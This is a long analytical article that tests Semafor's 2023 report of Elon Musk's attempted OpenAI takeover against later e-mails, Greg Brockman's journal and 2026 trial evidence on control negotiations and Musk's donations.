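# Semafor's 2023 report that Elon Musk tried to take over OpenAI in 2018

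## What Semafor reported, and on what sources

On 24 March 2023 the news site Semafor published *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* by Reed Albergotti. Albergotti reported that Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had offered in early 2018 to take control of the organisation and run it himself. According to the article, the other founders refused, and Musk left and stopped his donations.

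Before Semafor's report, the public explanation for Musk's exit was a possible conflict of interest with his car company, Tesla. The new account mattered because Musk was then accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable origins. If Albergotti was right, Musk had wanted to run OpenAI himself, and his withdrawal of money had helped turn it into a business. Albergotti did not name his sources. E-mails, private notes and sworn testimony have since come out, mostly through a lawsuit Musk brought against OpenAI, and readers can now check the account against them.

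### OpenAI and the official reason for Musk's exit

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, it promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). It wanted a leading institution with everyone's interests in mind to be ready when AI could match people at nearly every intellectual task. Such AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

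Four of the founders matter to this story. Musk, who ran Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Greg Brockman, previously chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a prominent machine-learning researcher, became research director.

The announcement also listed nine funders: Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, and the organisations Amazon Web Services, Infosys and YC Research. Together they had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. The announcement did not list individual commitments.

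OpenAI (2018) announced on 20 February 2018 that Musk would leave its board, in a post mainly about new donors. It wrote that he "will continue to donate and advise the organization", and that his leaving would remove "a potential future conflict" as Tesla focused more on AI. Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and Holden Karnofsky remained as directors. OpenAI mentioned no disagreement. The press accepted OpenAI's explanation, and Fortune repeated it the next day in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018).

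Musk qualified this account a year later. In February 2019, when OpenAI was in the news for withholding the full version of a text-writing program that it thought people might misuse, he tweeted that he "didn't agree with some of what" the OpenAI team wanted to do and that it was "better to part ways on good terms" (quoted in Futurism's *Elon Musk*). *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX* (Gismatullin, 2019) reported that he also said he had to focus on engineering and manufacturing problems at his two companies, and that he had not been closely involved with OpenAI for more than a year. Musk had therefore publicly acknowledged a disagreement four years before Semafor's article, though he did not say what it was about.

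### The six claims

Albergotti published the story in the twice-weekly newsletter he produced with Matsakis (Albergotti and Matsakis, 2023). He wrote there that Musk's tweets criticizing OpenAI's change from nonprofit to business "got me thinking, and then reporting". His account contains six main claims. He attributed some to "people familiar with the matter" and gave no source for the others.

1. *In early 2018 Musk told Altman that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google.* Albergotti attributed this to people familiar with the matter.

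2. *Musk proposed to take control of OpenAI and run it himself.* This is the sentence that made the headlines, and it has no attribution of its own. It follows directly on the first claim, so Albergotti very likely meant the same people to stand behind both, but a reader has to assume that.

3. *Altman, Brockman and others refused.* The refusal has no attribution. The "power struggle" that Albergotti placed after it does, again to people familiar with the matter. He then wrote that Altman "stepped in", and cited tax documents showing that Altman added the title of president in 2018 to his seat as a director. Those documents establish a change of title and nothing about the reason for it.

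4. *Musk then left the board, and few people at OpenAI believed the official reason.* Albergotti described a farewell speech at OpenAI's offices in which Musk dwelt on the conflict of interest and most employees did not entirely believe him. He gave no source for the speech or for its reception. He did grant the Tesla explanation "some truth", since Tesla had already hired away the OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy to work on self-driving cars.

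5. *Musk had promised roughly $1 billion over a period of years and given $100 million, and his payments stopped after he left.* Albergotti attributed this to people familiar with the matter.

6. *The loss of Musk's money left OpenAI unable to pay for large-scale training and helped push it towards a for-profit arm in March 2019 and then $1 billion from Microsoft.* Albergotti cited no one for the shortfall or for its effect.

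The second claim is vague. Albergotti did not say whether "control" meant a majority of shares, a majority on the board, the post of chief executive, or some arrangement through one of Musk's other companies. He gave the date only as "early 2018". He named only Altman and Brockman among those who refused, and the article does not mention Sutskever.

A larger omission is that Albergotti never mentioned the founders' negotiations over a for-profit OpenAI in August and September 2017. In those talks, Musk sought a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. The talks became widely known only when OpenAI began to release e-mails in March 2024, and OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) dates their collapse to September 2017. Someone who had read only the Semafor article would have thought that Musk made a single bid, in early 2018, and that the idea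 of a for-profit company arose after he stopped funding OpenAI.

The article describes two pledges of about $1 billion. Near the top, Albergotti wrote that the backers had pledged $1 billion "as a group", which matches the founding announcement. Further down, he wrote that Musk himself had promised roughly the same amount. Both statements could be true if Musk had privately agreed to cover whatever the others did not give, but a source may also have confused the two. Albergotti's sources for the $100 million figure may have been repeating Musk, who had tweeted it on 15 March, nine days before publication. Albergotti quoted the tweet in the article. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI put the amount it had received from Musk at "less than $45M".

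On the sixth claim, Albergotti was more careful in the article than in his newsletter introduction to it. The article put a second cause between the end of Musk's payments and the creation of the for-profit arm. Albergotti wrote that in the autumn of 2018 it became clearer to some people at OpenAI that the transformer, a neural network design from Google, would benefit from ever larger and costlier training. In *Elon Musk reportedly tried and failed to take over OpenAI in 2018*, The Verge's reporter noted that Semafor had not said outright that the lost funding drove OpenAI to Microsoft, and called this "a plausible interpretation". Albergotti came closer to saying so in the newsletter's opening lines, where he wrote that Musk "helped spur that decision" by going back on his pledge. He cited no source for this inference. There is also reason to doubt that Musk's exit alone created the need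 for money. On the day OpenAI announced his departure, it wrote that it was widening its base of funders because its next phase would mean spending more on staff and computing.

Semafor prints its reporters' opinions under a separate heading, here "Reed's view", which contains several of the article's most quotable lines. In that section, Albergotti argued that the dispute "has little to do with" OpenAI's for-profit status. He thought Musk was stung at having no part in the most exciting thing in technology, and was motivated by ego and power as well as a real wish to see AI arrive safely. He added that Musk may believe he is the only person who can make that happen. The six claims do not depend on these opinions. However, the headings do not fully separate opinion from reporting. In the news section, Albergotti wrote that Musk "reneged" on a planned donation, which assumes that Musk had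 made a firm promise, and a reader would want to see proof of that.

### What eight unnamed people can establish

Semafor talked to eight anonymous people "familiar with the inside story". Outright invention is unlikely with that many sources, especially since the reporter, Albergotti, put his name to the account and both Musk and OpenAI could have promptly contradicted it. Albergotti explained the anonymity in the newsletter, writing that the industry is secretive and that many people in it fear Musk's wrath.

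The eight people were sources for the whole article, which runs from OpenAI's founding to the spring of 2023 and covers Altman's shareholding and Musk's temper as well as the events of 2018. It is impossible to tell how many of them spoke about the takeover bid, though "people" implies at least two.

Readers also can't tell how the sources knew. The first claim is about something Musk told Altman. Unless others were present or Musk put it in writing, only those two knew it first hand, and everyone else heard it from one of them. If five employees all heard the story from Altman in 2018, their agreement five years later adds very little to Altman's word. There is no evidence that the sources learned of it this way, but the article doesn't rule it out.

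In March 2023 Musk was publicly attacking OpenAI and, as Albergotti reported, planning his own AI company, so a story in which he had tried to take over OpenAI, failed, and cut off its funding suited OpenAI very well. Some details, such as the mood of the staff during Musk's speech and what Altman told people about his reasons for taking no shares, suggest sources who worked at OpenAI or were close to it. The report that ChatGPT's success made Musk "furious" could have come from his own circle, or from someone guessing. OpenAI's official silence does not help identify the sources, because a company can decline to comment while its staff talk privately to reporters.

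People with an interest in a story may still be telling the truth. A reader in March 2023 could reasonably conclude that people with some access to OpenAI had described Musk's exit this way, and that the outline was probably right. The date, the sums, the motives and the unattributed statements deserved less trust. Elsewhere in the article, Albergotti stated as fact that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, "has 1 trillion parameters" (the adjustable numbers inside a model), though OpenAI had published no such figure.

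### First responses and the press

OpenAI declined to comment. Musk did not answer Semafor's request, so Albergotti instead quoted what Musk had posted on Twitter that Friday: the words "I'm sure it will be fine" and a meme of the puppet Elmo, with a caption about AI falling into the hands of "a ruthless corporate monopoly". Musk was not responding to the published article, since the newsletter already included this material, and he did not mention 2018.

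Musk's earlier complaints that year were about what OpenAI had become. Fortune (2023) reported that on 17 February, a month after Microsoft's latest multibillion-dollar investment, he called OpenAI "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft" and said this was "not what I intended at all". In his tweet of 15 March, he asked how a nonprofit to which he had given about $100 million had become a for-profit worth $30 billion.

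Altman did respond to those tweets. In an interview with the podcaster Kara Swisher on 23 March, he called Musk "a jerk" and said, "Most of that is not true, and I think Elon knows that." He was disputing the idea that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and Semafor's article did not come out until the next day. The remark could be mistaken for a denial of the takeover bid because Prakash (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’*, reported it alongside Semafor's story. On another podcast, released on 25 March, Altman said that Musk was "obviously attacking us some on Twitter", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says his 'hero' Elon Musk is 'obviously attacking'* (2023).

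The coverage of the following months contains no direct denial from Musk. He had a good opportunity to deny the report on 16 May 2023, when David Faber of CNBC asked whether, in return for his money, he should have got "some level of control perhaps in retrospect". Musk answered, "I fully admit to being a huge idiot here," then talked about competing with Google and recruiting Sutskever. Faber assumed that Musk had not obtained control. Musk did not dispute this or say whether he had ever asked for control, and a viewer who had not read Semafor would probably have concluded that he had not. His silence is weak evidence in either direction, since he had also not answered requests from Semafor and other reporters.

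By 9.45 that morning, New York time, Sherbrooke Record's *Sam Altman didn't take any equity in OpenAI, report says* (2023) had repeated one of Semafor's side findings. Business Insider's *Elon Musk reportedly left OpenAI's board in 2018* (2023) contrasted the takeover bid with the official explanation for his departure and credited Semafor throughout. The Verge and Fortune did much the same. All of them sought comment from Musk or OpenAI but received no comment on the bid, and none cited its own source for it.

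Some later coverage changed details of Semafor's report. Gizmodo's *Elon Reportedly Pulled Out of OpenAI* said Musk and the other backers had put more than $1 billion into OpenAI, whereas Albergotti had written only that they pledged it. The Indian news agency IANS left "reportedly" out of its headline, so Lokmat Times' *Elon Musk tried to take over OpenAI in 2018, but failed* (2023) presented the bid as fact. When Fortune (2023) wrote about Musk's offer to lead OpenAI in September, half a year after Semafor's report, it still credited the story to Semafor alone.

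## What the founders' e-mails and notes show about control

### Who released the documents, and why

The first documents came out on 5 March 2024, almost a year after Semafor's article, when OpenAI responded to a lawsuit from Musk. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) printed some of his e-mails alongside the company's account of his demands in the 2017 talks. According to *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024), the company was using his own words to show that he had supported the change he was now attacking.

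Musk then included more of the founders' correspondence in his court filings. On 13 December OpenAI (2024) replied to his latest filing with a longer collection, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. An online compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, arranges both sides' e-mails by date.

In January 2026 Musk's lawyers revealed that they had Brockman's private journal. The journal was previously unknown and runs to hundreds of pages, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. On 16 January OpenAI responded by publishing longer passages around the lines Musk had quoted. The trial in Oakland that spring added numbered exhibits. Field catalogued them for The Verge in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*.

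OpenAI chose documents to show that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his control, and Musk chose his to show that his co-founders had promised him a charity while privately planning a business.

### The control talks of August and September 2017

Other founders shared Musk's idea of a for-profit company. After a meeting with Musk on 13 July 2017, Brockman noted that Musk thought the nonprofit structure "may not be the right one now", and that Sutskever and Brockman himself agreed. On 11 August, an OpenAI program beat top players at a one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote to the other three that night: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." OpenAI blacked out the opening of this e-mail, and the rest does not mention control.

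That month, Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI, wrote to his money manager, Jared Birchall, that "Elon wants to have control to prevent this from going squirrely", according to a later version of The Verge's list. On 28 August she sent Musk notes of a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever, who had asked whether he required absolute control and for how long. They would not accept any one person having absolute control of AGI, so they wanted a guarantee that power would be spread more widely after the first two or three years. Zilis thought they would accept "near full control" for Musk in the meantime if he gave the company five to ten hours a week. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start their own company.

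The evidence for the share of equity Musk wanted is a text message of 4 September that describes him as "fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60". OpenAI says Zilis sent it to Brockman, while the compilation lists Brockman as the sender and Zilis as the recipient. OpenAI is probably right, because the sender was explaining Musk's position to someone with questions about it and had just mentioned "your overrule provision", an idea that came from Brockman and Sutskever, according to Zilis's August notes. The message is still Zilis's impression of what Musk wanted, not a demand in his own words.

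Birchall sent Musk an ownership table that September, which was later shown at the trial. Field reports that it gave Musk 51.20% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, which left just under 16% for employees and anyone else. Birchall called it a "more user friendly version" of a table that "Ilya and Greg are proposing". So Sutskever and Brockman, who later objected to Musk's control, had proposed a table that gave him a majority. They had also bargained their own shares up. In August Zilis had thought they would each settle for a little over a tenth of Musk's stake, but this table gave each of them more than a fifth of it.

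In another exchange that month, Musk's co-founders sent him an ownership table for approval, and he answered, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here." The table does not prove that they were happy with the split, since they may have been writing down the least he would accept.

### How the board plan would have worked

Sutskever had suggested that Musk appoint three directors and that the other founders take one seat each. In the early hours of 13 September, Musk replied that he should appoint four. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to twelve people, or more likely sixteen.

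Four directors would make up 57% of a seven-member board and 25% of a sixteen-member board, a share Musk called his "min comfort level". But he also proposed that all but one of the existing directors must agree before anyone could join the board or be removed from it, so any two directors could block a newcomer.

On a board of seven, a newcomer needs six votes. The other founders have only three, so at least three of Musk's four appointees must agree. This stays true as the board grows, as long as Musk appoints none of the new directors, because a newcomer to a board of *n* needs *n* − 1 votes and the directors Musk did not appoint have only *n* − 4.

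| Directors on the board | Musk's share of seats | Votes needed to add another | Fewest of Musk's four who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 12 | 33% | 11 | 3 |
| 16 | 25% | 15 | 3 |

Musk would have lost his majority when the eighth director joined, but any two of his appointees could have delayed that indefinitely. This reading of the e-mail assumes that his appointees would have voted as he wished. Musk did not spell it out and may not have noticed it. He wrote that he was "super tired" and that the plan seemed "approx right", and he expected that a sensible board would almost never be split by a single vote. Any two of the other founders could also have blocked new directors, but that would only have preserved his majority.

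The two sides argued over this at the trial. Newsday (2026) reported Musk's testimony that his majority stake and his four seats out of seven would have been diluted as the company took on shareholders. OpenAI answered that nothing guaranteed he would ever give up his board majority. The e-mail supports Musk's account of his intentions, but it also supports OpenAI's point that nothing would have forced him to follow through. Press accounts can obscure his initial majority. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) described his four seats as part of a twelve-member board, where he would have had only a third of the votes, but the e-mail gives twelve as a later target.

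### The end of the talks

That September Musk texted Zilis and others that they should get going on "the OpenAI B Corp, as I promised Greg and Ilya". A B-corp, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Musk had Birchall register one in Delaware on 15 September under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The registration is strong evidence that Musk wanted a for-profit OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that he was attempting a takeover, because he had promised two co-founders he would set up the company, and registering it did not settle who would own it.

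Five days later Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an e-mail headed "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had signed. They wrote that they had been about to make a final commitment the day before when they realised they had made a mistake. They said the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that he did. As an example, they reminded him that he had said he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he also said he hated the job.

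This is the best written evidence that Musk asked to be chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman were repeating his words to him, and he did not dispute them in his published replies. They also asked Altman why the chief executive title mattered so much to him, and complained that his reasons kept changing. Semafor's "power struggle" therefore involved at least two men who wanted to run the company.

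Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up equity and personal control to keep working with Musk, and asked all four founders to meet that day. OpenAI has written that "we came close to accepting Elon's terms". Musk replied to them nine minutes later, "Discussions are over." He told them either to leave and do something on their own or to continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to stay. In a second message he said this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

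### Early 2018 and the Tesla proposal

Musk's bid for a majority of the shares and the chief executive's post was over by late September 2017, more than three months before the period Semafor gave. He made another proposal, concerning Tesla, around the start of 2018.

On 31 January Musk wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". This matches Semafor's first claim almost exactly. It also weakens one doubt about Albergotti's sources, because they did not have to rely on Altman for the remark when Musk had sent it to three people and copied in others.

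In this e-mail, Musk rejected a plan to raise money by selling a new digital currency, but he did not ask for control of OpenAI. He saw two ways forward, "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", perhaps both at once. He said expanding OpenAI would take much larger donations and a stronger board. If things did not improve, he said, he would cut his involvement to almost nothing and publicly distance himself.

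Within a day Musk had settled on Tesla. Late on 31 January Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla the previous June, e-mailed him that OpenAI's most promising option was to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", a now-famous phrase. Karpathy proposed that OpenAI help Tesla build fully self-driving cars and that the extra sales pay for AI research. Musk forwarded the e-mail to Sutskever and Brockman early on 1 February, calling it "exactly right" and writing that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google".

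OpenAI's lawyers blurred this distinction. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that Musk's proposed "for-profit pivot" would let OpenAI use "Tesla as its cash cow". Both phrases come from Karpathy, but he used "for-profit pivot" for a different option, in which OpenAI would build its own product. The lawyers also quoted the e-mail of 31 January without the sentence in which Musk named a larger OpenAI as a possible way forward.

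OpenAI says Musk began pressing for a merger with Tesla in the autumn of 2017, before the January proposal, and Brockman's notes of 6 November support this. They record Altman suggesting how to tell Musk no: "we wanna do openai, if you wanna do inside tesla it's ok". Brockman wrote in the same entry that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla". The evidence for a refusal in early 2018 is weaker. Brockman argued for expanding OpenAI on the evening of 31 January, but that was before Musk forwarded Karpathy's e-mail. The compilation contains no written reply to the forwarded message, so the only evidence that the founders declined is OpenAI's later statement that they did.

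Semafor's "early 2018" therefore fits the Tesla proposal and the remark about Google. Its description of Musk offering to take control of OpenAI and run it himself fits September 2017 better. The description could still apply to 2018, because Musk ran Tesla and would have had authority over a laboratory inside it, though neither he nor Karpathy wrote about who would lead the laboratory. Albergotti or his sources probably merged the two episodes.

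Musk's private messages also support the official reason for his exit, a conflict of interest, more than Semafor's report did. In February 2018 he told Zilis that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla, and that OpenAI had "little chance" of being a serious force if he focused on AI at Tesla. That November he wrote to Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence that OpenAI could find the resources to compete with Google and had "decided to attempt that through Tesla instead". Musk was planning a rival to OpenAI, which was a larger conflict of interest than OpenAI had disclosed.

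### Evidence in Musk's favour

Musk withdrew his own terms in September 2017 and told the others to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or leave, which makes it hard to believe he was determined to take over the organisation by any means. He testified that his co-founders "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously", according to Bloomberg Government, and the "Honest Thoughts" e-mail largely supports him. Its writers admitted that they had hidden their concerns during the talks and had let the prospect of making money drive their decisions.

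They then gave Musk reason to think the for-profit plan had been dropped. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and on 22 September Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with it too. She wrote that they knew they would have to guarantee that they would not go off and do something else. OpenAI has written that in early October Musk asked, through Zilis, for two more seats on the nonprofit's board as part of such a commitment, and that Brockman and Sutskever never agreed.

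Brockman's journal is the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. On 6 November 2017 he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were setting up a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He thought converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Semafor gave no hint that, three months before Musk left, his co-founders were thinking of removing him.

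Another entry, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk*, concerns money. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," Brockman wrote. A fuller copy of the article shows that he went on to ask, "Financially, what would take me to $1B?" and to complain that Musk's terms would ruin "the economics". OpenAI has always attributed the refusal to its mission. Brockman may well have feared an AGI dictatorship, but he was also thinking about his own share.

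### Selective quotation

OpenAI replied that Musk had "cherry-picked" the journal, and the longer passages do change the meaning of some extracts. Musk's lawyers had written that he insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" philanthropic. The full notes of that September 2017 call show him asking how to "transition from non-profit to something" that was philanthropic in essence and also a "B-corp or C-corp" (a C-corp is an ordinary company). Brockman had written in the journal that Musk could correctly accuse them of hiding that they still wanted the for-profit "just without him", but the lawyers' filing left out those last three words. The full sentence hardly makes OpenAI look better, because Musk had known since July that they wanted a for-profit, and they were hiding their wish to do it without him.

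OpenAI itself printed the words "we want him out", and the longer text does not soften them. The company acknowledged that the founders "privately considered removing Elon from our board" and said they wanted to avoid a merger with Tesla and end the deadlock over his need for control. They did not remove him, and OpenAI points to a line in the same entry recording Sutskever's view that doing so would be morally wrong. It adds that nobody ever told Musk they had accepted his conditions for staying a nonprofit.

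Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted parts of the journal when she refused to dismiss the case before trial. She held that Brockman's musings could be read in several ways, one of which would support Musk's claim of fraud, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026). The trial did not settle which reading was right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The judge dismissed his claims on that ground.

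The published record has other weaknesses. OpenAI blacked out names and whole passages in its posts, and the public has seen only fragments of a journal hundreds of pages long. Timestamps also differ between copies. OpenAI's December post puts both of Musk's replies and Altman's at 2.17 p.m. on 20 September, while the compilation has Musk's second reply at 3.08 and Altman's the next morning. Each side could search the other's papers for the lawsuit, so an e-mail that directly contradicted this sequence of events would probably have come out. Conversations are harder to check. According to OpenAI, Musk said on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, but the company has published no notes of that remark.

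## How much money Musk promised, gave and withheld

### The origin of the $1 billion

The $1 billion figure was Musk's idea. OpenAI wrote in March 2024 that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. On 22 November 2015, nearly three weeks before the launch, Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

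Musk was offering to guarantee a group pledge, which probably explains why Semafor described both a group pledge and a personal promise. He would owe whatever the other donors didn't give. By OpenAI's count, they eventually gave a little over $90 million, so his share of a full $1 billion would have been about $900 million. A source who remembered that as "roughly $1 billion" would have been close.

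It is harder to say how firm the offer was. Musk wrote "This is real" just before making it, but OpenAI cut those words from the quotation in the body of its post, which makes the $1 billion look more like a bluff. On the other hand, Musk set no dates, and OpenAI did not expect to need most of the money for years, so he could not have fallen behind schedule. Semafor's word "reneged" is fair only in the loose sense that Musk offered to make up a shortfall, a very large one appeared, and he cut back his giving.

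He also testified that his gifts were conditional on OpenAI staying a nonprofit and keeping its work open. If so, he could argue that the guarantee lapsed when OpenAI changed. The jury never reached that question, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

By November 2017 Musk was unhappy about how little the others had given. Brockman's notes, which OpenAI published in 2026, record him complaining that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash and "thought I'd be one piece". He said the people named on OpenAI's website had not contributed. But he had offered to cover that risk. Brockman also recorded a conversation with Zilis based on the assumption that Musk would not provide the billions himself, because he would not give up on Mars. Brockman wondered why not, if Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything. The founders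 seem to have resented his caution without treating the 2015 e-mail as a commitment they could enforce.

Later accounts attributed the group's pledge to Musk alone. During the trial, Bloomberg Government reported that OpenAI had said at its launch that Musk would eventually donate up to $1 billion.

### What he actually gave

The amount Musk said he had given OpenAI fell over time. A week after his March 2023 tweet about donating $100 million, he wrote that he had given "the first $100 million". The Tribune's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI* reported that he put the figure at about $50 million in his CNBC interview in May, and that only about $15 million could be traced to him.

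The money is hard to trace because Musk did not give it to OpenAI directly. While OpenAI waited for its tax exemption, he gave through YC.org, a charity that received donations for OpenAI. After that he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money, and the fund then passes it to a charity, normally on the donor's advice. Anyone searching tax returns for gifts from Musk would miss much of the money, so $15 million was a minimum.

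In its request for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) used this arrangement to argue that Musk "did not make any cash donations to OpenAI" and therefore could not sue. Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected that conclusion in her January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, noting that nobody had identified an instance in which an intermediary failed to pass his money on.

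In Musk's *Complaint* (2024), filed that February, his lawyers put his contributions between 2016 and September 2020 at more than $44 million. OpenAI gave its figure of "less than $45M" five days later and may have been replying to that number. The figure in his second lawsuit, filed in August, was $44.6 million, according to TweakTown's *Elon Musk files lawsuit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman for tricking him*.

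By January 2026 the total was about $38 million, which the judge listed among the undisputed facts. Musk reluctantly accepted this figure on the witness stand. OpenAI's lawyer asked him several times whether he had given anywhere near $1 billion. Musk first spoke of his reputation and ideas, saying that without him OpenAI "would not exist", then answered, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." This is the best figure available, because Musk was seeking damages and had a strong reason to claim more.

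Musk's $38 million includes $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020, which leaves about $25.3 million in other gifts. The judge described those as $5 million a quarter "from 2016 to 2017". Eight such payments would total $40 million, more than he gave in all, so he cannot have paid that amount every quarter. Five payments would total $25 million, which is close to the actual figure. Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* reports that Birchall, Musk's money manager, testified that the quarterly payments lasted about a year.

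Rent does not explain why the earlier total was higher, because the $44 million seems to include it. Musk's lawyers listed a donation of $3.48 million for 2019, exactly $290,000 a month, and the judge found that the money he gave after leaving the board was for office space. In the complaint, his lawyers also described the rent as something he paid "in addition" to his donations, but they seem to have been mentioning the same money a second time.

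| Period | Musk's complaint, 2024 | Judge's figures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | about $35 million | about $28 million |
| 2018 to September 2020 | about $9 million | just under $10 million |
| Total | over $44 million | about $38 million |

The two accounts roughly agree on how much Musk gave after 2017. The judge divided the money at his resignation in February 2018 rather than at the new year, but the few weeks of rent in between make little difference. The accounts differ by about $7 million on the first two years, and the public copy of OpenAI's 2025 motion omits the breakdown that might explain why.

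### A third of the money, or 70%?

Musk's $38 million is 3.8% of $1 billion, but a much larger share of what OpenAI's nonprofit raised. In 2024, OpenAI said it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, which puts his share at no more than a third. OpenAI told the court that its tax filings show about $133.2 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020. $38 million is 29% of that total.

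Musk's remark about supplying 70% of the cash may still have been accurate when he made it. By the judge's figures, he had given roughly $28 million by then. If that was 70%, the other donors had given about $12 million. That would mean they gave about $80 million over the next three years, reducing his share. This estimate is rough because it depends on a percentage Musk mentioned in conversation.

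In January 2026, Musk's lawyers gave another percentage, claiming that his $38 million was 60% of OpenAI's early seed funding, according to The News International's *Musk seeks $134bn payout from OpenAI, Microsoft in wrongful gains dispute*. That implies a seed total of about $63 million, less than half of what the nonprofit had received by 2020. Musk was OpenAI's main funder in its first two years but gave less than half of its funding over all five years.

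### When the payments stopped

Semafor reported that Musk's payments stopped after he left. His large gifts in fact stopped earlier, and his smaller ones went on much longer.

OpenAI says Musk withheld money during the 2017 talks over who would control it, and that Reid Hoffman, another of the original funders, "bridged the gap to cover salaries and operations". OpenAI did not say how much Hoffman paid or for how long. It seems to have had little in reserve that autumn and to have been strained by the loss of Musk's $5 million a quarter, since it needed Hoffman's help to pay its staff.

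Musk gave his reason in the e-mail that ended the talks, writing that he did not want to be a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup". At the trial, he called himself "a fool" for having funded OpenAI, Michigan Public (2026) reported. In his sworn deposition, he said that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled", and that he then stopped the quarterly payments.

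The two sides' accounts imply different motives. Musk may have cut off the money while he was still bargaining for a majority of the shares, to put pressure on people whose salaries he paid, or he may have stopped to protect himself because the talks had made him distrust them. Both could be true, and the judge did not record the date of the last quarterly payment, which would help to decide between them. Brockman's journal shows that Musk's suspicion was reasonable, but Musk had been happy to plan a start-up that September as long as he would control it. OpenAI also wrote that he might have resumed funding if Brockman and Sutskever had accepted his conditions for staying.

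Musk continued to pay OpenAI's rent after he left the board. He made his last payment on 14 September 2020, more than two and a half years later, and gave just under $10 million in that time, about a quarter of his total. OpenAI had announced in 2018 that Musk would continue to donate, and Semafor was wrong to report that he did not. Its sources may have been thinking only of his large gifts, which ended about five months before he left.

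Musk testified that he stopped paying the rent because he no longer trusted Altman after OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3, Courthouse News reported. OpenAI announced the licence on 22 September 2020, eight days after his last payment. The timing fits his explanation if the first payment he withheld was the next month's rent.

### Did OpenAI run out of money?

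Semafor reported that the end of Musk's payments left the nonprofit with "no ability to pay the astronomical fees" of training AI on supercomputers. The founders' messages do not support that claim for 2018. In November 2017, after the quarterly gifts had stopped, Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for the coming year and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster".

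Altman was more definite a year later. On 17 December 2018 he told Musk, in an e-mail that OpenAI has published, that "we should have enough for the next ~2 years even with aggressive growth". He had some reason to sound confident, since he was writing to a former backer who expected OpenAI to fail, and he didn't say what he meant by aggressive growth. But by his estimate the money would last until about the end of 2020, and OpenAI announced its for-profit arm less than three months after he wrote, so it is hard to believe that an immediate shortage forced the decision.

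Musk's exit made people nervous. Altman testified that "there were questions about what this would mean for our funding", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman's claim is weaker than Semafor's and more believable.

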